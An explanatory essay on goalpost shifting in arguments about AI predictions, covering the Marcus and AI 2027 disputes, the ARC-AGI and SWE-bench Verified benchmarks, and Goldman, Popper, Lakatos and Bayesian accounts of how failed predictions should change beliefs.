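# Goalpost shifting after AI predictions resolve

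## Predictions about AI, how they come due, and who has to judge them

Goalpost shifting means changing what would count for or against a claim after the result is known. The accusation is common in arguments about artificial intelligence, where people have made bold public predictions for years, many of which have now come due.

In December 2022, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the technology behind ChatGPT, made seven predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Two years later, in *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that they had "largely held true" for every model of 2024. A critic who counted the newer models' new abilities rather than their remaining faults would judge his predictions less favorably.

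In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and then destroy humanity. Within a year he wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, added that 2027 had never been a certainty. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the revision to mean that Washington had built its policy around a fantasy.

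Both disputes are less settled than the people in them suggest. Marcus judged his own predictions. He also declared AI 2027 a failure in November 2025, thirteen months before 2027 began, when only the scenario's early expectations about the pace of progress had come due.

### Skeptics and pessimists

Marcus is a capability skeptic, someone who predicts that AI systems, or a particular kind of AI system, will not reach some ability soon or at all. Kokotajlo is a risk pessimist, someone who predicts serious harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. People often group the two together as "critics of AI", but they disagree with each other at least as sharply as either disagrees with the industry.

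Judging a skeptic's prediction requires knowing exactly what the skeptic doubts. Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human intelligence) is achievable and might do a great deal of good. But he denies that large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT, will lead to it, because he takes their recurring faults to be inherent. Neither small improvements in language models nor AGI built some other way would refute him.

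Marcus has also criticized the pessimists, arguing in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (early 2026) that people who warned of imminent AGI had given the AI companies free publicity and made governments covet the technology. He approvingly quoted the writer Casey Mock, who said the doomers' forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". But he also called for much more work on AI safety, arguing that even ten or twenty years would not be long. Someone who shared his view of language models and also expected a later kind of system to kill everyone would belong to both camps.

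Many people belong to neither group, and those who forecast fast progress or safe outcomes make a useful comparison. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus had dismissed that guess by 30 November 2025, a month before it came due.

Skeptics and pessimists can also be proven wrong at different times. A skeptic who predicts that no machine will do something by 2029 is wrong as soon as a machine does it, but can be proven right only when 2029 ends. A pessimist who predicts a catastrophe by 2029 can be proven right at any time, but wrong only once the deadline passes. Without a deadline, the skeptic's "not soon" is hard to test, and the pessimist's "sooner or later" is impossible to refute.

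### What makes a prediction checkable

A prediction resolves when somebody can mark it true or false, ideally by a criterion that its author wrote down beforehand. This requires a stated event, a date, a probability and a criterion. The question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has all four. The event is a win for Marcus or for Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and the date is the end of 2027. In an early-2025 copy of the page, the probability of a Marcus win was 83%, with 54 forecasters taking part. The criterion is the list of tasks that Marcus and Brundage (2024) published when they made the bet.

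Predictions in ordinary prose usually lack at least one of these, and a missing probability is the hardest to notice. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. The contests they describe use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.01. A forecaster who said only "might happen" can claim afterwards to have meant 0.9 if the event happened or 0.1 if it did not, and so score 0.01 either way. A forecaster who honestly said 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, and looks worse.

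A stated year can mislead when the odds behind it appear only in a footnote. One on the front page of AI 2027 explained that the scenario depicted "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely year, and that the authors' median date for AGI was somewhat later. The median is the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. The two can be far apart, since a forecaster may think 2027 likelier than any other year and still give it only a one in five chance. In a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo says that his own median had already moved to 2028 before publication, too late to rewrite the scenario. So part of what looked like a retreat was a view he already held in April, but the title said 2027 and few readers would have looked for the footnote. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible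 destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back" his timeline, which was also true, since his later dates went well beyond 2028.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, looking back on the decision. Clark draws a comparison with finance, where you may be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. That is a reasonable thing to say about a risk, but it leaves no date on which a pessimist's warning can be judged wrong.

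Skeptics more often run into trouble with the criterion. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) set out tasks for a wager over what AI would manage by 2029. One was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify, and a proof checker could do most of the judging. Another was to read novels and answer questions about plot, character and motive, going beyond the literal text to "show a real understanding of the material". A skeptic and an enthusiast could read the same answers and honestly disagree about whether they show real understanding. Metaculus listed a 99% chance on a related question, whether AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. That question's title does not include understanding, so a forecaster could agree with both the 99% and Marcus. The later bet with Brundage also mixes the two kinds of task, listing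 the proof task with "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and "Nobel-caliber" discoveries.

Optimists have their own word of this kind, AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a critical newsletter piece, traces three tests for AGI at OpenAI. The company's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied the term to $100 billion in profit. At the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that for him personally, "I do think we're there". A prediction of AGI by some year cannot resolve until its author has picked a test, and the last of these three depends on Brockman's personal judgment.

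Numeric thresholds make predictions easier to judge, but people can still dispute the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles for AI systems, Astra scored 99.9% with one harness (the software scaffold around a model) and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If someone had predicted that no model would pass 90% in 2026 but hadn't specified the harness, both sides could have claimed to be right.

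Even a prediction with all four parts can be disputed when it comes due. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do that year, giving half of them about an 80% chance and half about 20%. One of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people objected that the agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) calls the outcome ambiguous and the forecast beaten "in spirit". The post also acknowledges that the author chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. A record that includes only predictions with clear outcomes will therefore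 tend to overstate what AI can do.

### The outsider's problem

Most people who need to know whether language models are a dead end, including officials, cannot work it out themselves. Clark argues in *GPT2, Five Years On* that much of the difficulty of AI policy comes from different assumptions about how fast particular capabilities advance, and an official has to adopt one of those assumptions without being able to test it. Such officials are outsiders, meaning people who must judge between experts without being able to assess their technical arguments.

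The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice facing two rival experts in a field where the novice has no opinions, or none he trusts enough to use. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

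Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because he can judge neither the technical premises nor how well they support the conclusion. He can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

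Judging a claim by how many experts believe it has a subtler flaw, which Goldman shows with probability. The strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false. An equally good colleague who reached the same view independently brings the ratio to nine. But if a follower adopts the expert's opinion 80% of the time, whether or not it is true, his agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.8, or one. The expert's ratio of three therefore stays the same however many such followers agree. Credentials also depend on the agreement of other experts, so they have the same weakness.

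Interests are often easier to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But identifying interests settles little when each side can name one on the other. Marcus has described AI 2027 as practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it was meant to warn people about what such companies are building.

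Goldman thinks track records "may provide the novice's best source" of evidence about who is an expert. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer could assess it in 2000, but anyone there will be able to on the day. If someone repeatedly makes claims that laypeople can only judge later, and keeps turning out right, a novice can conclude, without learning astronomy, that this person must know something. Goldman adds that novices can only occasionally get such a record. He also notes that many expert questions, such as how to land a craft on the moon, have countless possible answers, so luck is unlikely to explain success. Most AI predictions are closer to yes or no, so an outsider learns very little from one correct prediction of "no AGI this year".

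For some claims about AI, the method works much as Goldman describes. In November 2024 Ed Zitron, a writer sceptical of the AI boom, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, looked up Meta's accounts and found that revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Readers can follow that check without knowing anything about machine learning. Zitron gave no date, so a defender could still insist on a longer wait, but an outsider knows what evidence to look for.

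Revised predictions undermine Goldman's method because it depends on a claim meaning the same thing when it comes due as when it was made, as a predicted eclipse does. If a model answers the questions about the novel and an expert then explains that the real test was always understanding, not answering, the outsider has to judge whether the new test is better. That takes the technical knowledge he was using the track record to do without. Even if the explanation is correct, he is back to weighing arguments, the evidence he is least able to use. This can happen without bad faith. To score Kokotajlo's prediction fairly, an outsider has to know what a mode is and what a co-author's private median was before publication.

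### Why the dates now arrive so quickly

A forecasting record used to take decades to build up, but in AI it now takes months. Planned Obsolescence made its forecasts in mid-January 2026, and by early March its forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too conservative. In July, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after every model had failed the contest's hardest problem. By 13 August, Planned Obsolescence estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. Verdicts on the forecasters go out of date about as quickly. After the supposed postponement of AI 2027, eWeek reported that Kokotajlo's revised outlook put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. By the autumn of 2026, Zvi was reporting in his weekly newsletter, *AI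 #190*, that timelines to self-improving AI were shrinking again, back into 2027.

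## What counts as goalpost shifting and what counts as a fair correction

Someone has shifted the goalposts when four things are true: they held a standard beforehand, a result met it, they then changed the standard, and their confidence did not fall to match. A skeptic's standard is usually a task that a machine then does, while a pessimist's is usually a date that passes without the predicted harm. If any of the four is missing, the person has not shifted the goalposts, though they may have committed a different fault.

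### When one of the conditions is missing

Critics often attribute a standard to someone who never held it. Marcus, for example, asked for real understanding in his novel test, so a critic who tells him a model passed because it got the plot right is using a different standard. The same mistake happens with groups. One skeptic says that only a thinking machine could do some task, and then a machine does it. A second skeptic, who never agreed with the first, is unimpressed. A critic then concludes that "the skeptics" have moved the goalposts, although neither skeptic has changed their standard.

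Changing a standard that no result has yet met is ordinary revision. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, previewed ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025. The preview ranked AI agents by how many levels they completed and counted their actions only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). By the launch in March 2026, the foundation had adopted a formula that penalizes wasted actions heavily, which makes high scores much harder to get. The preview's winner had scored only 12.58%, so the new formula was not a way to avoid conceding that an AI had passed the test. Revisions shortly before a deadline are harder to judge. A critic can fairly ask Kokotajlo to answer for the AI 2027 milestones that had already come due when he revised his dates, but has to wait to judge the rest.

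Someone who keeps the same standard may be disputing the facts. For example, they may accept 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as the bar but count only the score with the neutral harness. Someone who accepts both the bar and the result and carries on as before is being stubborn, which is arguably worse than shifting the goalposts but easier for others to notice.

The last condition, unchanged confidence, matters most in telling goalpost shifting from fair correction. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created ARC-AGI, had long used the test to argue that language models could not handle unfamiliar problems. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well on it. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's response: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." Three months later ARC Prize released a harder test. Chollet had a new standard, but he had already made a public concession,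 so his case does not meet the condition.

How much confidence a person should lose depends on how strongly the test bore on the claim. A rough way to judge this is to look at how much weight the person gave the test while machines were still failing it. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites the nearly flat scores of GPT models on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence against rapid progress. It also argues that no result, not even a score of 100%, would show that a system is AGI. These views are compatible, because passing a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient. But once the scores rise, they no longer support the case against rapid progress, and the author should give up the confidence that was based on them.

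Goalpost shifting does not require bad faith. Someone who sincerely replaces a poor test with a better one is still shifting the goalposts if the old test had some bearing on their belief and they don't change that belief at all. In a fair correction, the person states the change openly, gives reasons that would have held whatever the result, and lowers their confidence if the result warrants it.

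### Things that look like goalpost shifting

An ambiguous claim may need clarifying after the result is known. This is easiest to accept when the intended meaning was already on record, as it was in the AI 2027 footnote about modes and medians. Without a record, a claim's meaning can shift a long way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues that language models drafted and human researchers revised, compares two answers from a single survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, it was 2116. Someone who had said only "AGI" could switch between those meanings, and so move the date by 69 years, without admitting an error. If a forecaster's clarifications always rescue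 the claim, readers have reason to doubt that they report what the forecaster originally meant.

A proxy is a measurable task that stands in for an ability nobody can measure directly. Replacing a proxy that proves faulty is reasonable. But if it was faulty when machines passed it, it was probably faulty when they failed it too, and anyone who cited those failures as evidence has to withdraw that evidence as well.

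A person may also openly change their mind. Planned Obsolescence describes deciding in the summer of 2026 that a forecast about AI writing papers for top mathematics journals "had now clearly fallen", then checking and finding the outcome more ambiguous. The mistake was conceding too quickly, which is the opposite of goalpost shifting.

The philosopher Antony Flew described a related fallacy in his 1975 book *Thinking About Thinking*. A Scotsman reads about a crime in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen, and says that no *true* Scotsman would do it. The Aberdeen crime disproves his first claim, but nothing could disprove the second, because he now uses "true" to exclude anyone who does such things. The same thing happens in arguments about AI when "machines can't reason" becomes "machines can't truly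 reason" and the speaker offers no way to find out whether a machine truly reasons. Most people who shift the goalposts at least name another task that a machine might one day do. The claim becomes testable again if the speaker explains what "truly" requires, such as solving problems unlike any in the training data.

Hindsight bias is an error of memory. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. People who do this misremember their standard rather than change it, and only a written record reliably corrects the error. Hindsight bias may contribute to the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as real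 intelligence once a machine has it.

### How people defend a failed prediction

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the forecasting tournaments, collected political experts' forecasts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* and asked them to explain the ones that failed. He called their arguments belief-system defences. Five of them, or close relatives, turn up in arguments about AI:

- A background condition changed. Someone who expected criminals to misuse GPT-2 can say that OpenAI prevented it by holding back the full model.
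- It almost happened. A pessimist whose catastrophe did not arrive can point to an accident that might have become one.
- It is only late. Kokotajlo still expects superintelligence, but his revised outlook put it around 2034.
- Forecasting proves nothing. A skeptic whose "not this decade" has failed can reply that nobody can forecast technology, so one miss has no bearing on the underlying view.
- The test was never the right one. OpenAI blamed the testing software when one of its models did badly on ARC-AGI-3.

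Complaints like these can be true. OpenAI's is a good example because outsiders could check it and might have found it false. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what OpenAI's staff found when they looked into the low scores of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on those games as a measure of progress, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer. But ARC Prize, which has no stake in OpenAI's scores, later ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on games it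 keeps private, and the same kind of change produced the gap between Astra's two scores.

The other four defences are harder for an outsider to check. "It almost happened" is nearly impossible to refute, since almost any accident might have been worse. "It is only late" becomes testable only if the forecaster gives a new date. "Forecasting proves nothing" is a respectable position if the person holding it also claims no credit for predictions that came true. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed used such defences more than those whose forecasts had succeeded, although luck and changed conditions can produce a success as easily as a failure.

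### Popper and Lakatos on rescuing a theory

Philosophers of science have argued over the same problem for most of a century. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some observations. If its defenders can explain away any observation, the theory gives no information about what will happen. Popper thought Marxism had become such a theory. In his account, Marx made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and events refuted them. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed, which saved the theory by making it untestable.

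Nobody can test a theory entirely by itself. Every test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, which link the theory to what people observe, and a defender can always blame one of those if the theory seems to fail. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper allowed a new auxiliary assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. Suppose a skeptic has said that only a general reasoner could pass some test, and a narrow system then passes it. Popper's rule would let the skeptic reply that the system had memorized similar questions and will fail on new ones, because that prediction can be tested. It would not let the skeptic reply that the system was only imitating reasoning, if nothing the system did could show otherwise.

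Imre Lakatos thought scientists were right to protect a promising theory from early failures. He therefore judged a research programme, a series of theories that share a central idea, by how it changes in response to anomalies. A programme is progressive if its modifications lead to new predictions, at least some of which turn out true, and degenerating if each modification only accounts for the latest anomaly.

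The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of the progressive kind. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned their assumption that they knew every planet. They calculated where an unseen one would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found it. The usual example of degeneration is the older astronomy that put the Earth at the center. Its defenders supposedly explained each awkward motion by adding another small circle, an epicycle, to a planet's path. Each circle fitted motions already observed and predicted nothing new. Historians doubt that astronomers kept adding circles this way, but the example still illustrates the distinction.

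Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later noticed an oddity in Mercury's orbit and proposed another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained the oddity. Le Verrier had reasoned the same way about Neptune, and proposing Vulcan was reasonable. But someone who rescues a theory this way earns credit only if the new prediction comes true. Lakatos also set no deadline for finding out, so a degenerating programme may always recover, and its defenders can always ask for more time.

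The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* argues that machines that nearly match a human ability often reveal a requirement that people had held without noticing. In a class discussion about whether a chatbot can be a friend, a student who had text-only friendships with people online realized that these friends would expect to meet if one of them happened to travel nearby, and would be hurt otherwise. Nobody had thought to mention this until chatbots could offer everything except the meeting. The essay argues that people similarly took knowing many common-sense facts to be a sign of understanding, and learned that it wasn't enough when language models saturated a test of it. It calls these discoveries false summits and, applying Lakatos, distinguishes them from illegitimate goalpost shifting by what the critic does next. A progressive critic gives a positive account of what is missing, builds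 a test for it and makes new predictions, while a degenerating critic adds denials to protect the conclusion that AI is not intelligent.

This distinction is useful, and someone without technical knowledge can apply part of it, since it is fairly easy to see whether a critic has proposed a new test. But the author uses only half of Lakatos's standard, which also requires that some of the new predictions be confirmed. Proposing the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit would pass the author's version, even though no such planet was found. ARC-AGI, the author's example of a progressive programme, now has enough results to apply the other half.

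### The ARC-AGI series

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, a chess program that beats everyone after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who picks up a new game in an afternoon. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) restate the definition in *ARC Prize 2025*, describing a general intelligence as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for.

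ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with the definition, consists of small puzzles on colored grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old ones should not help. The benchmark went unbeaten for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) still described it as unbeaten on 5 December 2024, when the best score on the private puzzles was 55.5% and the target was 85%. Fifteen days later o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

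ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required combining several rules, and an average puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, while the average person scored 60% (forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). By the end of that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% with extra software around it. *Summits and Goalposts* estimates that frontier models took about a year to approach human level.

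ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal might be, and then win. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains that it scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

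TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the later scores on the standard harness: 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and, at the beginning of September, 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise from Sol to Astra under the same conditions was already very large, but the most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features and Sol's 7.8% without them. Choosing the conditions after seeing the scores is the enthusiast's version of goalpost shifting, because it makes the claim stronger than the result supports.

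The three versions lasted about five years, one year and less than six months. Each time, ARC Prize had released a harder test or was working on one. Is that goalpost shifting?

The best argument that making new versions of ARC-AGI isn't goalpost shifting rests on a criterion Chollet published in December 2024, when o3 beat the first version. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer make "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Anyone who holds that standard has to keep making new versions to find out whether such tasks are still possible. The foundation likewise calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" in *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also can't have designed the third version's games to escape a defeat on the second, because it ran their public preview in July and August 2025, when AI was still doing badly on the second.

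ARC Prize also had a reason to distrust the old puzzles. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the color codes that ARC-AGI uses, and nobody had given them to the model, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training. This is decent evidence of exposure, but Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much the exposure helped. The problem is not limited to ARC-AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

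ARC Prize has also changed its rules in AI's favor. In the spring it said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, because a future AGI should not need special help. By September, after OpenAI complained, it was publishing both kinds of score side by side with labels. ARC Prize also admitted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had wrongly predicted that AI would need many more actions than people even in games it solved. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

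The criterion can be called a shift because it came five years after the first test and no single result can satisfy it. However many versions AI systems beat, someone may still think of another, and if nobody does, the designers might only have run out of ideas. A prediction about AGI in this sense could resolve only if people agreed beforehand how long designers must try and fail to make a new version.

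The standard for "easy for regular humans" has also loosened. Two people tried the private puzzles of the first version and scored 97% and 98%. On the second version, the average person scored 60%. For the third, ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of ten testers could finish it. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", but the first number meant that people could solve every game, while the second measured efficiency. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% by the efficiency formula. The headline therefore exaggerated the gap at launch, though it was still huge.

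In September, ARC Prize wrote that it had made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Neither the launch announcement nor the April version of the paper contains such a statement, although ARC Prize may have made the point elsewhere. According to the paper, the leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. Readers who took that at face value in April had some reason to feel misled by the September statement.

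These objections show that ARC Prize sometimes oversold its tests, but not that the new versions were a way of avoiding a result. Judged by the four conditions, the new versions mostly weren't. The criterion was public before the second and third versions existed, and ARC Prize conceded some points after both o3 and Astra.

Chollet's broader claim about language models is more open to challenge. Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that he called them a dead end on the way to AGI on a podcast in 2024. Chollet used low ARC scores to support his skepticism about scale. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument that GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% despite its size, while people consistently scored above 95%. Part of this has held up. According to the foundation, language models that answer without extended reasoning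 still did poorly on the first version of ARC in March 2026, so making them larger was not enough. In Lakatos's terms, this was a risky prediction that came true, which counts for the programme.

But the systems that did pass were language models with reasoning added, and many people who heard "dead end" would have thought it covered those too. Restricting the claim to models without such reasoning is a defensible clarification, because the added reasoning is a real technical difference, but it is also a retreat. In January 2026 Chollet and his co-authors still placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction". In its post on Astra, ARC Prize calls the model a step change in capability but doesn't revisit that judgment.

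The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will show whether ARC Prize still requires tasks that ordinary people find easy. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. It's hard to see how ordinary people would find either easy. If ARC-AGI-4 consists of tasks that most people fail, its makers will have given up the standard that justified the earlier versions, and they should say so.

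### SWE-bench Verified

The withdrawal of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2026 was a much simpler case. The benchmark gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and checks its fixes with automated tests. On 23 February OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* both cover the findings. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

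Any competent programmer can check whether a test rejects a working fix, and the answer doesn't depend on which model did well or on beliefs about AGI. But nobody found that ARC-AGI marked correct answers wrong, and part of the reason for making new puzzles was that AI had become good at the old ones.

Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, and familiar problems make them look better, so neither skeptics nor enthusiasts gain an obvious advantage from dropping the benchmark. OpenAI's audit was biased toward finding tests that are too strict, because it looked at problems that models tended to fail. It would have mostly missed tests lax enough to accept a broken fix.

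If someone had bet that no model would reach 95% on SWE-bench Verified by some date, the fair course would be to cancel the bet, or to settle it on a replacement benchmark that both sides accept before they see the scores. An enthusiast who cited the benchmark's rising scores as proof of fast progress has lost some of that evidence, and so has a skeptic who pointed to the problems that models kept failing.

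## How much a failed prediction should change a belief

Faults in a test are usually harder to prove than those in SWE-bench Verified. Every test relies on auxiliary assumptions as well as the theory, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or one of those assumptions is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2019) quotes Duhem's remark that the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed".

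How much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory depends on how much the theory was to blame. If a machine passes a test that a skeptic expected it to fail, the fault may lie in the skeptic's theory or in the test. If a year passes without the harm that a pessimist expected, the theory may be wrong, or an assumption about timing may be.

### Dividing the blame

Bayesian reasoning offers a way to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumptions used with it. You list every combination of theory and assumption and assign each a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the result. You then multiply each prior by the probability of the observed result if that combination were true, and rescale the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the posterior probabilities, which are how likely you should now think each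 combination is.

The standard example is the moon, which appears to speed up very slightly over the centuries. Laplace calculated from Newton's theory that it should, and astronomers took this as a triumph for Newton. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched what astronomers saw. They treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter, rather than doubt Newton.

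This looks like a double standard, but Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that it was rational, using a calculation he first published in 1979. He supposed that an astronomer of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the tides 0.6, and that the two were independent. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out the arithmetic:

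- Newton is right and the tides don't matter: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This combination rules out the observed motion, so it drops out.
- Newton is right and the tides matter: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- Newton is wrong and the tides don't matter: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.
- Newton is wrong and the tides matter: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Dorling judged the observed motion to be fifty times as likely if the tides matter as if Newton were wrong and the tides didn't matter. Multiplying the last three numbers by 50, 1 and 50 gives 18, 0.06 and 2, which add up to 20.06. The probability of Newton's theory is therefore 18/20.06, or 0.897, almost unchanged. The probability of the assumption about the tides falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

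Newton's theory stayed probable because rival theories hadn't predicted that the moon would speed up either. Dorling guessed that an astronomer would have given only about 2% of the probability of Newton being wrong to theories that predicted anything of the kind. The result didn't depend on the astronomer being so sure of Newton at the start. When Dorling swapped the two priors, so that Newton's theory began at 0.6 and the assumption about the tides at 0.9, Newton's theory still fell only to 0.56, while the assumption dropped to 0.07.

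He contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory implied they would. A Marxist could still blame an auxiliary assumption, such as how kind employers would be, but Marx's theory would still become much less probable.

Someone who doubts that language models can reason is in a position more like Marx's than Newton's, because people who hold the rival view, that the models can reason, would expect them to pass tests of reasoning.

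Michael Strevens argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the Duhem problem has no solution. His alternative considers only that the failed prediction shows the theory and the auxiliary assumption cannot both be true. If the two are independent and had probabilities *h* and *a* before the failure, the theory's new probability is *h*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *ha*).

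With Dorling's priors, this formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of the assumption about the tides from 0.6 to 0.13. Newton's theory loses more than in Dorling's version because the formula ignores how badly rival theories did. Under the formula, the more confident someone is that the test is sound, the more a failed prediction lowers their belief in the theory. Someone who is certain of the test (*a* = 1) has to give up the theory completely.

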